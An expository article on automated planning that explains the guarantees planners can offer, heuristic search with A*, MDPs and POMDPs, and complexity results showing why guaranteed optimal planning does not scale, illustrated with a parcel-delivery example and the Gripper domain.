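# Scalability and optimality guarantees in planning

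## What a planner does and what it can guarantee

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program, called a planner, can work out which actions lead to a goal or earn reward. The planner receives a description of the current situation, the available actions, what each action changes, and what should be true at the end. It returns either a plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions, or a policy, which assigns an action to every possible state of the world. The field goes back to the 1950s. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute developed STRIPS, one of its oldest languages, and used it around 1970 to control a wheeled robot named Shakey.

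A planner is meant to solve many kinds of problems, unlike a program written for one job. In their 2013 textbook *A Concise Introduction to Models and Methods for Automated Planning*, Geffner and Bonet stress that the same planner should handle stacking blocks, routing trucks or solving a sliding puzzle, with no built-in knowledge of blocks or trucks. This generality makes planning computationally demanding. Some planners guarantee that no plan is better than the one they return, but they become very slow as problems grow. Others can solve much larger problems, usually without that guarantee. Planners can offer several quite different kinds of guarantee, and distinguishing them requires a precise definition of a planning problem.

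### A delivery task

A van and a parcel start at a depot, and the parcel should end up at a house. Driving directly from the depot to the house costs 5. Driving from the depot to a village costs 2, and so does driving from the village to the house. Loading and unloading the parcel cost 1 each.

This is a classical planning task. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) lists the assumptions behind the term. Three matter most: the initial state is fully known, each action has exactly one outcome, and only the planner's actions change the state. A state is the set of facts, or atoms, that are true at a given moment, such as at(van, depot) or in(parcel, van). An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which add some atoms and delete others. Loading the parcel at the depot requires both the van and the parcel to be there; it adds in(parcel,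 van) and deletes at(parcel, depot). The goal is also a set of atoms, here just at(parcel, house).

Most planners read such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits the description in two. As Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, explain, the domain declares the types of object, the kinds of fact and the general form of each action, while the task supplies the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. The loading action would look roughly like this:

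```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p - parcel ?v - van ?l - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?l) (at ?v ?l))
  :effect (and (in ?p ?v) (not (at ?p ?l))
               (increase (total-cost) 1)))
```

Before searching, a planner typically fills in the parameters with every suitable combination of objects, a step called grounding. The delivery task has 12 ground actions (three loads, three unloads and six drives). Its seven atoms give 2⁷ = 128 conceivable sets of atoms, but only 12 describe situations that the van and parcel can get into. Real tasks are larger. Aiello and Georgievski calculate that with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, the load action alone has 45 million ground instances. Every extra yes-or-no fact also doubles the number of conceivable states, which is the main reason planning is so hard in the worst case.

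A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is executed and the last state satisfies the goal. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs. "Load, take the direct road, unload" is a plan of cost 7. "Load, drive to the village, drive to the house, unload" has one more action but costs 6. No plan costs less, so the village route is optimal.

Optimal planning requires a plan of minimum cost, with a guarantee that no plan in the model has a lower cost. Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, so either route would be acceptable, even if the van first drove around empty in circles. *Bilevel MCTS for Amortized O(1) Node Selection in Classical Planning* (2025), however, reserves "satisficing" for planners that still try to shorten their plans and uses "agile" for those that ignore quality altogether. Anyone can check that a plan is valid by stepping through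 it. Optimality is harder to establish because, as Geffner and Bonet point out, it is a claim about all plans, including those the planner never examined.

### Heuristics and lower bounds

A planner can make claims about plans it has not examined, usually by using a heuristic, a function h(s) that estimates the cost of reaching the goal from state s. The true minimum cost is h*(s). In the delivery task, h* is 6 at the start, 5 once the parcel is in the van, 3 when the loaded van reaches the village, 1 when it reaches the house, and 0 after unloading. If no plan exists from s, the state is a dead end and h*(s) is infinite.

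A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the true cost, that is, if h(s) ≤ h*(s) in every state. One admissible heuristic for deliveries counts the loading and unloading still to do. It gives 2 at the start, where the true cost is 6. A more accurate one adds the parcel's shortest road distance to the house, which gives 2 + 4 = 6 at the start. This heuristic is also admissible, although it underestimates the cost in some states. With the van at the house and the parcel back at the depot, it still gives 6, but the true cost is 10 because the van must first drive back empty to fetch the parcel. A heuristic that assumed the van always takes the direct road would give 7 at the start, and that single overestimate would make it inadmissible.

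An admissible heuristic gives a lower bound on the cost of any plan. Suppose a planner has found the plan of cost 6 and the sharper heuristic gives 6 for the initial state. No plan can cost less than 6, so the planner has proved its plan optimal without looking at any other. The cruder heuristic gives a bound of only 2, so the planner still has to search to rule out plans that cost less than 6. A heuristic that can overestimate gives no such bound. Guaranteeing optimality requires both an admissible heuristic and a search algorithm that uses the bound, such as A*. Learned heuristics tend not to be admissible.

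### When actions can fail

Now suppose the road between the village and the house has a level crossing that is shut half the time. A van that finds it shut returns to the village, at a cost of 2. The formerly optimal plan now fails on half of all runs, because the van may still be in the village when the plan tells it to unload at the house. The van needs a policy, for instance one that assigns "drive to the house" to the state "loaded, in the village", so that it keeps trying until it gets through. On average this takes two attempts and costs 4. The village route therefore has an expected cost of 1 + 2 + 4 + 1 = 8, and the direct road, which still costs 7, becomes the better choice.

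The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a, s′), a distribution over initial states, a time horizon and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1). The usual aim is to maximise the expected discounted return, which is the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Discounting makes later rewards count for less. Geffner and Bonet show that a discounted problem is equivalent to an undiscounted one in which the process has a 1 − γ chance of ending at every step.

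The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows that policy. Under the best policy it is V*, and with no time limit it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

V*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · V*(s′) ]

The value of a state is the value of its best action. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest value in each state.

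In the delivery example, suppose that completing the delivery earns a reward of 20 and ends the process, each action's cost counts as a negative reward, and γ = 0.9. With the loaded van at the house, unloading yields 20 − 1 = 19. In the village, the best action is to try the crossing, so the value there satisfies V* = −2 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 19 + 0.5 × V*), which gives V* ≈ 11.91. At the depot with the parcel loaded, the direct road is worth −5 + 0.9 × 19 = 12.10 and the village road is worth −2 + 0.9 × 11.91 ≈ 8.72, so the optimal policy takes the direct road. The policy also assigns an action to the village, even though a van following it from the depot never goes there.

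In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the state is hidden from the agent, which receives only observations whose probabilities depend on the state and the last action. A POMDP policy maps belief states, which are probability distributions over the possible states, to actions.

### Six kinds of guarantee

Four of the guarantees a planner can offer concern its answer to a single task. The delivery example without the crossing can illustrate all four.

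- A sound planner returns only plans that work. It never returns "load, drive to the village, unload" as a way of getting the parcel to the house.
- A complete planner finds a plan whenever one exists. If the direct road closes, it still finds the way through the village.
- An optimal planner returns a plan of minimum cost, here the one that costs 6.
- A planner with bounded suboptimality returns a plan that costs at most a stated factor or amount more than the optimum. With a factor of 1.2 the limit is 7.2, so the direct road at 7 is acceptable and a plan of cost 8 is not.

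Soundness and completeness are independent. A program that always reports failure is sound, since it never returns a bad plan. Completeness puts no limit on running time, so experimenters also report coverage, the number of test tasks that a planner solves within fixed limits of time and memory.

An algorithm that converges in the limit may never reach the exact answer. Value iteration, a standard method for MDPs, starts from guessed values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Suppose that in the delivery example every value is already correct except that of the loaded van in the village, for which the guess is 10. Successive rounds give 11.05, 11.52, 11.74 and 11.83, approaching 11.91 without ever reaching it. In practice, the method can stop once the two sides of the equation differ by less than ε in every state. According to Geffner and Bonet, acting on the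 current values then loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) compared with the optimum. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this maximum loss is 0.2.

In robot motion planning, guarantees often hold only in the limit of infinitely many samples. A robot moves through a continuous space, so many planners sample random positions and connect them into paths. *Asymptotically Optimal Sampling-Based Motion Planning Methods* (Gammell and Strub, 2020) distinguishes two properties of such planners. A planner is probabilistically complete if its chance of finding a path, where one exists, goes to one as the number of samples goes to infinity. It is asymptotically optimal if the cost of its best path converges to the optimum. The first property does not imply the second. *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* (Karaman and Frazzoli, 2011) proved that, under mild conditions, widely used sampling-based planners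 converge to a path cost that is not optimal, and introduced two variants, PRM* and RRT*, that do converge to the optimum. In most practical problems, even these variants have zero probability of finding an exactly optimal path after finitely many samples. Asymptotic optimality alone also does not bound how far the path is from the optimum when the robot has to start moving.

The last kind of guarantee covers a distribution of tasks rather than any single task. Schnitzer and colleagues test a finished policy on a sample of tasks and derive a guarantee from the results. An example might be that, with 99% confidence, the policy has at least a 90% chance of delivering on time in at least 95% of the tasks drawn from this distribution. The 99% allows for an unlucky sample, and the 95% for tasks on which the policy does badly. Researchers call such statements "probably approximately correct". In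 the paper's small example, an agent must survive five steps, each with slip probability p, so it succeeds with probability (1 − p)⁵. That is about 0.90 when p is 0.02 and 0.59 when p is 0.1. The certified lower bound, computed from 250 sampled values of p and 1,000 runs on each, stays just below the true curve.

A guarantee over a distribution can also concern cost. *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2025) bounds the expected gap between the cost of the path found and the optimal cost, averaged over problems from a fixed distribution. The bound is the average gap on the training problems plus an error term that roughly halves when the number of training problems quadruples. Individual paths can still be far from optimal when the average gap is small. For example, the expected gap is 0.1 if one delivery in a hundred costs 10 more than the optimum and the rest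 are optimal.

### The model and the objective

All six guarantees hold relative to a model of the world. If the model leaves out the level crossing, a planner can correctly prove that the village route is valid and optimal for that model, and the van will still get stuck half the time. A guarantee over a distribution similarly assumes that future tasks come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Schnitzer and colleagues leave for future work the cases where the distribution changes, such as moving a policy from simulation to a real robot.

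Planning models do contain mistakes. Pereira and colleagues built a planner whose optimality proofs rest on explicit assumptions about the task, which it checks before searching. These checks exposed an error in a training task from the 2023 International Planning Competition, in which robots paint floor tiles. The initial state listed one tile as both occupied by a robot and clear, so a second robot could legally move onto it. A sound planner could have returned a plan that put two robots on one tile, and the plan would have been valid under the model. One practical remedy is to observe what happens and replan. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) treats this feedback as essential for robots because it lets them correct for changes that the current plan did not anticipate. Replanning helps the robot recover but does not restore the original guarantee.

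Guarantees of optimality and bounded suboptimality are also relative to a stated objective, the cost or reward written into the planner. Without the crossing, the village route costs 6 for certain and the direct road 7, so a planner that minimises cost picks the village route. With the same roads and costs, a planner that maximises discounted reward with γ = 0.9, as before, picks the direct road because it reaches the reward one step sooner. With the van loaded at the depot, the direct road is worth 12.10 and the village route −2 + 0.9 × (−2 + 0.9 × 19) = 11.59. Both planners are optimal for their own objectives, but neither proof of optimality shows which objective is closer to what the van's owner wanted.

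## Why guaranteed optimality does not scale

A proof that a plan is optimal has to rule out every better plan, and the number of states such plans could pass through grows exponentially with the size of the task. Researchers call this growth state explosion. The delivery task with one parcel has 12 reachable states. Each further parcel multiplies that number by four, because it can be in any of three places or in the van, so 10 parcels give about 3.1 million states and 15 give 3.2 billion. A task described by 30 independent yes/no facts has 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion. A computer that examined a billion states per second would need about a second for 30 facts, 18 minutes for 40, 13 days for 50 and 36 years for 60.

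Finding the shortest path through a graph is easy when the graph fits in memory, as a road map does. Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) explain in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* that a planner instead gets a short description of an exponentially larger graph.

A huge number of states does not by itself make a task hard. A task that starts with sixty light switches off and requires turning them all on has 2⁶⁰ states, but the optimal plan is obviously to flip each switch once. If an algorithm could find shortcuts like this in every task, state explosion would not be a problem.

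### Bylander's result

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, gave strong evidence that no such algorithm exists. He proved that deciding whether a grounded STRIPS task has any plan at all is PSPACE-complete. The term comes from a hierarchy of problem classes:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube.
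- NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in PSPACE, because a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in the class.

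Planning is not obviously in NP, because a plan can be too long to check in polynomial time. For example, a task can have 30 facts that act as the digits of a binary counter, all starting at 0, and one action for each digit. The action changes its digit from 0 to 1 if all the lower digits are 1, and resets those lower digits to 0. If the goal is for every digit to be 1, the only plan steps through every value of the counter, which takes 1,073,741,823 actions.

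Even so, deciding whether a plan exists takes little memory. To find out whether a plan of at most N steps leads from state A to state B, Bylander's algorithm tries every state M as a halfway point and recursively checks whether N/2 steps suffice from A to M and from M to B. For the counter, 30 levels of recursion are enough, and each stores only a few 30-bit states. But the algorithm can be very slow, since the number of checks can reach about 2⁹³⁰.

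Bylander showed that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by translating computations into planning tasks. He turned each possible step of a memory-limited computer into an action, so that a plan exists exactly when the computation ends in "yes". A planner that was fast on all tasks could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

Planning stays PSPACE-complete even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. Bylander conjectured that it would become easier with a single effect and a bounded number of preconditions, but *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this is wrong for two preconditions. With one precondition and one effect, the exact complexity is still unknown. For this case, the paper reports a two-week computation proving that no task with six facts needs more than 39 actions, although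 six facts give 64 states.

### The same worst case, but different in practice

Optimal planning has the same worst-case complexity as deciding whether any plan exists. Bylander expressed optimisation as the yes/no question of whether there is a plan with at most k actions, which is also PSPACE-complete. The halfway-point algorithm can answer this question, and if k is large enough, it is equivalent to asking whether any plan exists.

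The difference between finding a plan and finding a shortest plan also appears in easier classes of task. Suppose actions have no preconditions and each makes up to three facts true. A planner can decide whether a plan exists by checking that every goal has an action that achieves it. But finding the *fewest* actions that together achieve all the goals is NP-complete, because choosing an action for one goal affects how many others remain to be achieved. Similarly, a planner stacking blocks can always put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up, but Bylander cites proofs that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

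Optimal planners can be far slower than satisficing ones. In *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, Helmert and Röger (2007) discuss Gripper, a standard test domain in which a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. Two state-of-the-art optimal planners could solve at most 8 of the 20 benchmark tasks within reasonable limits of time and memory. FF, a satisficing planner, solved all 20 in a few milliseconds. Poor heuristics could explain the optimal planners' results, so Helmert and Röger worked out what would happen if the heuristics were almost perfect.

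### An almost perfect heuristic

They considered a heuristic that knows the true remaining cost h*(s) and subtracts a small constant error c, without going below zero:

(h* − c)(s) = max(h*(s) − c, 0)

This heuristic is admissible and far more accurate than any a planner can expect to have. Helmert and Röger point out that if a polynomial-time heuristic were this accurate in any of the benchmark domains they considered where optimal planning is NP-hard, it would imply P = NP.

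The standard optimal search algorithm, A*, examines states in order of f(s) = g(s) + h(s), where g(s) is the cost of reaching s from the start and h(s) is a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. So f(s) estimates the cost of the lowest-cost plan through s. If f(s) is below the optimal cost, A* must examine s before it can guarantee optimality, because a lower-cost plan might run through s. Helmert and Röger counted these unavoidable states, of which there are none when the heuristic is perfect.

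In Gripper with four balls, every action costs 1 and the optimal plan has 11 actions: pick up two balls, cross, put them down, go back, and do the same with the other two. After the robot picks up its first ball, g is 1 and h* is 10. A heuristic that underestimates by 1 gives 9, so f is 10, which does not rule out a 10-action plan through this state. The same is true of every other state on an optimal plan before the goal.

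There are many such states. For n balls, the number of reachable states is

2 × (2ⁿ + 2n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ + n(n − 1) × 2ⁿ⁻²)

The first 2 is the number of rooms the robot can be in. The terms in brackets cover the cases where the robot carries no ball, one ball in either arm, or two balls, and the powers of 2 count the ways to distribute the remaining balls between the rooms. For four balls, this gives 2 × (16 + 64 + 48) = 256.

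In 128 of the 256 states, each room contains an even number of balls, if carried balls count towards the robot's room. All of these states lie on some optimal plan except the two in which all the balls are in one room and the robot is in the other. When the error is 1, A* must examine all of the remaining 126 states except the goal, which makes 125.

The states with an odd number of balls in each room lie on plans of 13 actions. With an error of 3, their f is 10, which is again below 11, so A* must examine them too, except for eight that are already 11 actions from the start. It must also examine one of the two exceptions, which brings the total to 125 + 120 + 1 = 246 states. This is almost the whole state space, so A* has essentially no advantage over breadth-first search, which uses no heuristic.

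| Balls | Length of optimal plan | Reachable states | Needed at error 1 | Needed at error 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 256 | 125 | 246 |
| 8 | 23 | 11,776 | 5,885 | 11,758 |
| 12 | 35 | 376,832 | 188,413 | 376,806 |
| 16 | 47 | 10,092,544 | 5,046,269 | 10,092,510 |

When the number of balls increases from 4 to 16, the plan becomes about four times as long, but the number of states needed at error 1 grows about 40,000-fold.

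This happens because the balls are interchangeable. There are 6 ways to choose which pair goes on which trip with 4 balls, and about 82 billion with 16. All of them are optimal, so even a very good heuristic gives the search no basis for preferring one to another. In 1977 Ira Pohl proved that A* needs to examine only a linear number of states if the heuristic's error is constant. But as Helmert and Röger explain, his proof assumes that different orders of actions never lead to the same state, which is false in all common planning benchmarks.

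The same problem arises outside Gripper, in a family of block-stacking tasks where the robot must move the top block of a tower to the bottom. It has to set the other blocks aside, and it can divide them into temporary piles in many equally good ways. With a heuristic error of 1, A* must examine 3,749 states for 10 blocks and 2,605,384 for 14.

These results apply to A* and similar algorithms that prune only with an admissible heuristic and by recognising states they have already seen. They do not cover symbolic search, which handles whole sets of states at once, or planners that translate the task into a logical formula. They also do not cover symmetry reduction, which treats equivalent states as one. In Gripper, only the number of balls in each room and in the robot's arms matters, not which balls they are. With 16 balls, symmetry reduction shrinks about ten million states to 96. Helmert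 and Röger note that a planner exploiting this symmetry can solve arbitrarily large Gripper tasks in low-order polynomial time.

### Uncertainty makes the guarantee more expensive

When actions have uncertain outcomes but the agent can see the state, finding an optimal policy takes fairly little computation, provided the input lists every state. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues review the earlier result that such Markov decision processes are in P when the number of time steps is limited. If the input instead describes states by facts, the number of states can again grow exponentially with the size of the input.

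The problem becomes PSPACE-complete when the agent cannot observe the state directly, even if the input lists every state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the best action can depend on everything the agent has observed so far. With two possible observations per step, a five-step problem has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible observation histories at which the agent must act. If it has two actions available at each, there are 2³¹ policies, or about 2.1 billion. A 30-step problem has about a billion histories, so even writing down one action for each would be a large job.

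Efficient algorithms often cannot guarantee even a near-optimal policy. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk showed in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that, for several kinds of POMDP, polynomial-time algorithms either cannot guarantee a policy within a constant factor or a constant amount of the optimum, or could do so only if certain complexity classes were equal.

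Allowing a fixed loss, say 5 units of reward, does not help. Multiplying all the rewards in a problem by a million does not change which policy is best, but it makes a loss of 5 equivalent to 0.000005 in the original units. The approximate problem can then become as hard as the exact one.

In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that it is undecidable whether an infinite-horizon POMDP has a policy whose value exceeds a given threshold. No program can answer this question correctly for every POMDP, even with unlimited time and memory. The related problem of finding a plan whose probability of success exceeds a threshold illustrates the difficulty. A program can try longer and longer plans and stop when one is good enough, but if no such plan exists, the search never ends.

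Discounting makes approximation possible because rewards in the distant future hardly count. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, all rewards after the first 100 steps add less than 0.0003 to the discounted total. A planner can therefore stop at 100 steps with little loss, but with two possible observations at each step, there are still 2¹⁰⁰ possible observation histories.

Planning is harder still when control is split between agents that cannot share what they see. Bernstein and his co-authors proved that finding an optimal joint policy for just two cooperating agents is NEXP-complete, even when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The result holds even if the two agents' combined observations always reveal the exact state.

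The proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which the task is to decide whether tiles can cover a square board so that all neighbouring tiles match. A 20-bit number is enough to specify a board about a million squares wide, which has about a trillion squares. In the corresponding planning problem, each of two agents receives the location of a randomly chosen square and must name the tile that belongs there, without knowing the other agent's square. The two squares may be the same or adjacent, so the agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they have agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the whole board. A short problem description can therefore require a joint policy with about a trillion consistent answers.

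### Which results depend on unproved conjectures

Bylander's theorem rules out a fast general planner only if P ≠ PSPACE, which has not been proved. The decentralised result requires no such assumption, because P ≠ NEXP is a theorem.

| Problem | Result | What rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a classical plan exists, or one with at most k actions | PSPACE-complete (Bylander) | P ≠ PSPACE, unproved |
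| Optimal policy for a finite-horizon POMDP | PSPACE-complete (Bernstein and colleagues) | P ≠ PSPACE, unproved |
| POMDP policy within a constant factor or amount of the optimum | Hard for several variants (Lusena and colleagues) | Depending on the variant, P ≠ NP or P ≠ PSPACE, both unproved, or P ≠ EXP, proved |
| Exact threshold question for an infinite-horizon POMDP | Undecidable (Madani, Hanks and Condon) | Holds unconditionally |
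| Optimal joint policy for two agents | NEXP-complete (Bernstein and colleagues) | P ≠ NEXP, proved |

A stronger claim, that decentralised control takes more than exponential time in the worst case, is still conditional. It holds if EXP ≠ NEXP, where EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

Two other limits hold unconditionally, whether or not P equals PSPACE. The Gripper numbers come from counting states, though they apply to only one family of algorithms. No planner can write out the counter's billion-step plan in fewer than a billion steps, even if it could quickly establish that the plan exists.

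AI systems have recently settled several old questions in complexity theory, but the ones that matter most here remain open. On 3 December 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P versus NP was still open. A proof that P ≠ NP would also establish P ≠ PSPACE, since PSPACE contains NP. P ≠ PSPACE is therefore the safer assumption, but it is also unproved. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

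In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used hardness assumption, with a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic NP-complete problem about satisfying logical formulas. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c > 0, where n is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the refutation removes the support for lower bounds that relied on the hypothesis but does not prove them false. The planning results above did not rely on it. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result.

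The new algorithm also doesn't help solve planning tasks in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory.

### Do worst cases matter?

Bäckström and Jonsson acknowledge that many planning researchers have found these complexity results disappointing or even irrelevant. Most benchmark domains are only NP-complete or easier, and many planners do well on them. One reason is that practical tasks rarely need exponentially long plans like the counter's. If plans have polynomial length and each step is easy to check, planning drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete. NP-completeness is also less discouraging than it used to be. Fortnow writes in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that current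 tools can solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems, and he treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches rather than give up.

The Gripper result supports part of this objection. A suitable algorithm can solve Gripper optimally in polynomial time, so the PSPACE-completeness of planning in general cannot explain why optimal planners struggled with it. The worst-case complexity of planning is a poor guide to how hard a particular domain will be.

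Optimal planning can be hard even on typical tasks. In Gripper, the number of balls fully determines the task, so the worst case and the average case are the same. Finding a good plan is trivial, but proving that no shorter one exists takes most of the computation. The objection that worst-case results do not reflect typical tasks is therefore much stronger for satisficing planning than for optimal planning, at least with A*.

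It is less certain how far this extends beyond Gripper. Helmert and Röger proved their theorems for block stacking and for an elevator domain only for chosen families of tasks, and left average cases to future work. They also measured competition tasks, where the elevator domain showed the same exponential growth, reaching 461,691 unavoidable states for 13 passengers at an error of 1. The evidence from block stacking and parcel logistics was less conclusive. One nine-block task required only 411 states at an error of 1, though this rose to 21,135 at an error of 5.

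Better algorithms can avoid some of this computation. Symmetry reduction does so in Gripper because the balls are interchangeable. If each ball had to go to a different room, swapping two of them would change the task, and the planner would need another way to avoid examining every order in which the robot could deliver them.

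## How heuristic search keeps or loses optimality

Many of the faster planners are versions of A* that drop a condition its optimality guarantee depends on. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced A*, and its optimality proof makes clear which shortcuts destroy the guarantee and which only weaken it.

### A* step by step

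A* divides the states it has reached into open ones, which it has yet to expand, and closed ones, which it has already expanded. Expanding a state means generating every state that a single action leads to. For each state s, A* stores the cheapest path to s found so far and its cost, g(s). It then works as follows:

1. Open the initial state, with g = 0.
2. Select the open state with the lowest f(s) = g(s) + h(s). If it is a goal state, stop and return the path to it.
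3. Otherwise, close the state and generate its successors. Reaching a successor this way costs g(s) plus the cost of the action.
4. Open every new successor. If A* already knew the successor but has now found a cheaper path to it, store the cheaper path, and reopen the successor if it was closed. Go back to step 2.

Suppose two routes lead from a start state S to the goal. The route through A costs 1 + 3 = 4 and the route through B costs 1 + 4 = 5, so the true remaining costs are h*(A) = 3 and h*(B) = 4. The table shows how A* runs with two heuristics, both of which are 0 at the goal.

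| | h(A) = 3, h(B) = 2 | h(A) = 6, h(B) = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| After expanding S | f(A) = 4, f(B) = 3 | f(A) = 7, f(B) = 5 |
| After expanding B | f(A) = 4, f(goal) = 5 | f(A) = 7, f(goal) = 5 |
| Next selection | A, which lowers f(goal) to 4 | The goal |
| Cost of the plan returned | 4 | 5 |

With the first heuristic, A* has a plan of cost 5 after expanding B. It continues because f(A) is 4, so there could be a plan of cost 4 through A. If it stopped when it generated the goal rather than when it selected the goal for expansion, it would return the worse plan even though the heuristic is admissible.

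With the second heuristic, A* never expands A. The heuristic estimates the remaining cost from A as 6 when it is really 3, so the better route looks worse than the plan A* has already found.

### Why A* is optimal with an admissible heuristic

The proof relies on the fact that, at every moment before A* stops, every optimal plan passes through at least one open state v with a correct g(v). A correct g(v) means that A* has found an optimal path to v.

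This is true at the beginning, when S is open with g = 0. Later, the path has a last state that A* has closed with a correct g. Expanding that state also gave the next state on the path a correct g. The next state must be open, because if A* had closed it earlier with a higher g, step 4 would have reopened it.

Now let C* be the cost of an optimal plan. If h is admissible, then h(v) ≤ h*(v), so

f(v) = g(v) + h(v) ≤ g(v) + h*(v) = C*

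Suppose A* were about to return a plan of cost C > C*. The f value of the goal state would be C, since h is 0 there. But v is open and f(v) is at most C*, so A* would select v first. A* therefore cannot return a plan that costs more than the optimum. It eventually stops because a planning task has finitely many states and A* reopens a state only when it finds a strictly cheaper path.

The proof uses the heuristic only at states on one optimal path, so A* would still return the plan of cost 4 if h(B) were 100 and h(A) were 3. Overestimates can make A* return a suboptimal plan only if they affect every optimal plan and are large enough. For instance, h(A) can be as high as 3.9 without changing the result, because f(A) is then 4.9, still below 5.

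### Consistency

A heuristic is consistent if, for every action that leads from a state s to a state s′ at cost c,

h(s) ≤ c + h(s′)

When a heuristic is consistent, its estimate never falls by more than the cost of the action taken. Hart and his co-authors describe this as a kind of triangle inequality. Their example is a road map, with the straight-line distance to the destination as the heuristic. Driving 10 km can bring a car at most 10 km closer in a straight line.

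A consistent heuristic that is zero at the goal is also admissible. To see why, apply the inequality to each action of an optimal plan from s, with costs c₁, c₂, …, cₙ:

h(s) ≤ c₁ + h(s₁) ≤ c₁ + c₂ + h(s₂) ≤ … ≤ c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ + h(goal) = h*(s) + 0

A consistent heuristic can overestimate if its value at the goal is above 0. For example, a heuristic that is 5 in every state is consistent but overestimates near the goal. A* still returns optimal plans with it. Futuhi and Sturtevant prove that A* behaves identically with two heuristics that differ by the same amount in every state, so a constant 5 is equivalent to a constant 0. Admissibility is therefore not necessary for optimality, though it is sufficient.

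Admissible heuristics can be inconsistent. In the two-route example, the first heuristic is consistent if h(S) = 3. If h(S) = 4, it is still admissible but inconsistent, because the estimate drops from 4 at S to 2 at B while the action between them costs only 1. If no plan from S costs less than 4, no plan from B can cost less than 3, so the estimate of 2 at B is lower than the bound that h(S) implies.

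With an inconsistent heuristic, A* can return a suboptimal plan unless it reopens states as in step 4. Suppose an action leads directly from the start to a state D at cost 3, a detour through C reaches D for 1 + 1 = 2, and the goal is a further 10 from D. Let h(C) = 11, which is exact, and h(D) = 0. A* expands D first, with g = 3, and then finds the cheaper path through C. It must reopen D to return the optimal plan of cost 12; otherwise it returns a plan of cost 13, even though the heuristic is admissible. With a consistent heuristic, A* has found the cheapest path to each state by the time it closes that state, so reopening is unnecessary.

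Hart and his co-authors also proved that, when the heuristic is consistent, any other algorithm that guarantees optimal plans and has no more information about the task must expand every state that A* expands, apart from possible differences in tie-breaking. To expand far fewer states, a planner therefore needs either more information, such as a better heuristic or knowledge of symmetries, or a weaker guarantee.

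### Lower bounds from simpler tasks

The usual way to build an admissible heuristic is to simplify the task so that every real plan remains valid and costs no more than before. The lowest-cost plan for the simplified task then cannot cost more than the lowest-cost real plan. For example, straight-line distance is the length of the shortest route for a car that can ignore roads.

One simplification keeps facts true once an action has made them true. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, a robot that has visited both rooms then counts as being in both at once and never has to travel back. *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains* (Helmert and Mattmüller, 2008) shows that for an even number n of balls, the simplified task takes 2n + 1 actions and the real one takes 3n − 1. With 16 balls, the heuristic value is therefore 33, while the real task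 takes 47 actions. In block stacking, the heuristic value can fall to about a quarter of the number of actions required. Computing this heuristic is also NP-hard in general.

Pattern databases simplify the task by ignoring all variables except a small chosen set, called a pattern. States that agree on the pattern become a single abstract state. Before the search begins, the planner computes the lowest cost from each abstract state to the goal and stores it in a table, so evaluating a state during the search takes one lookup.

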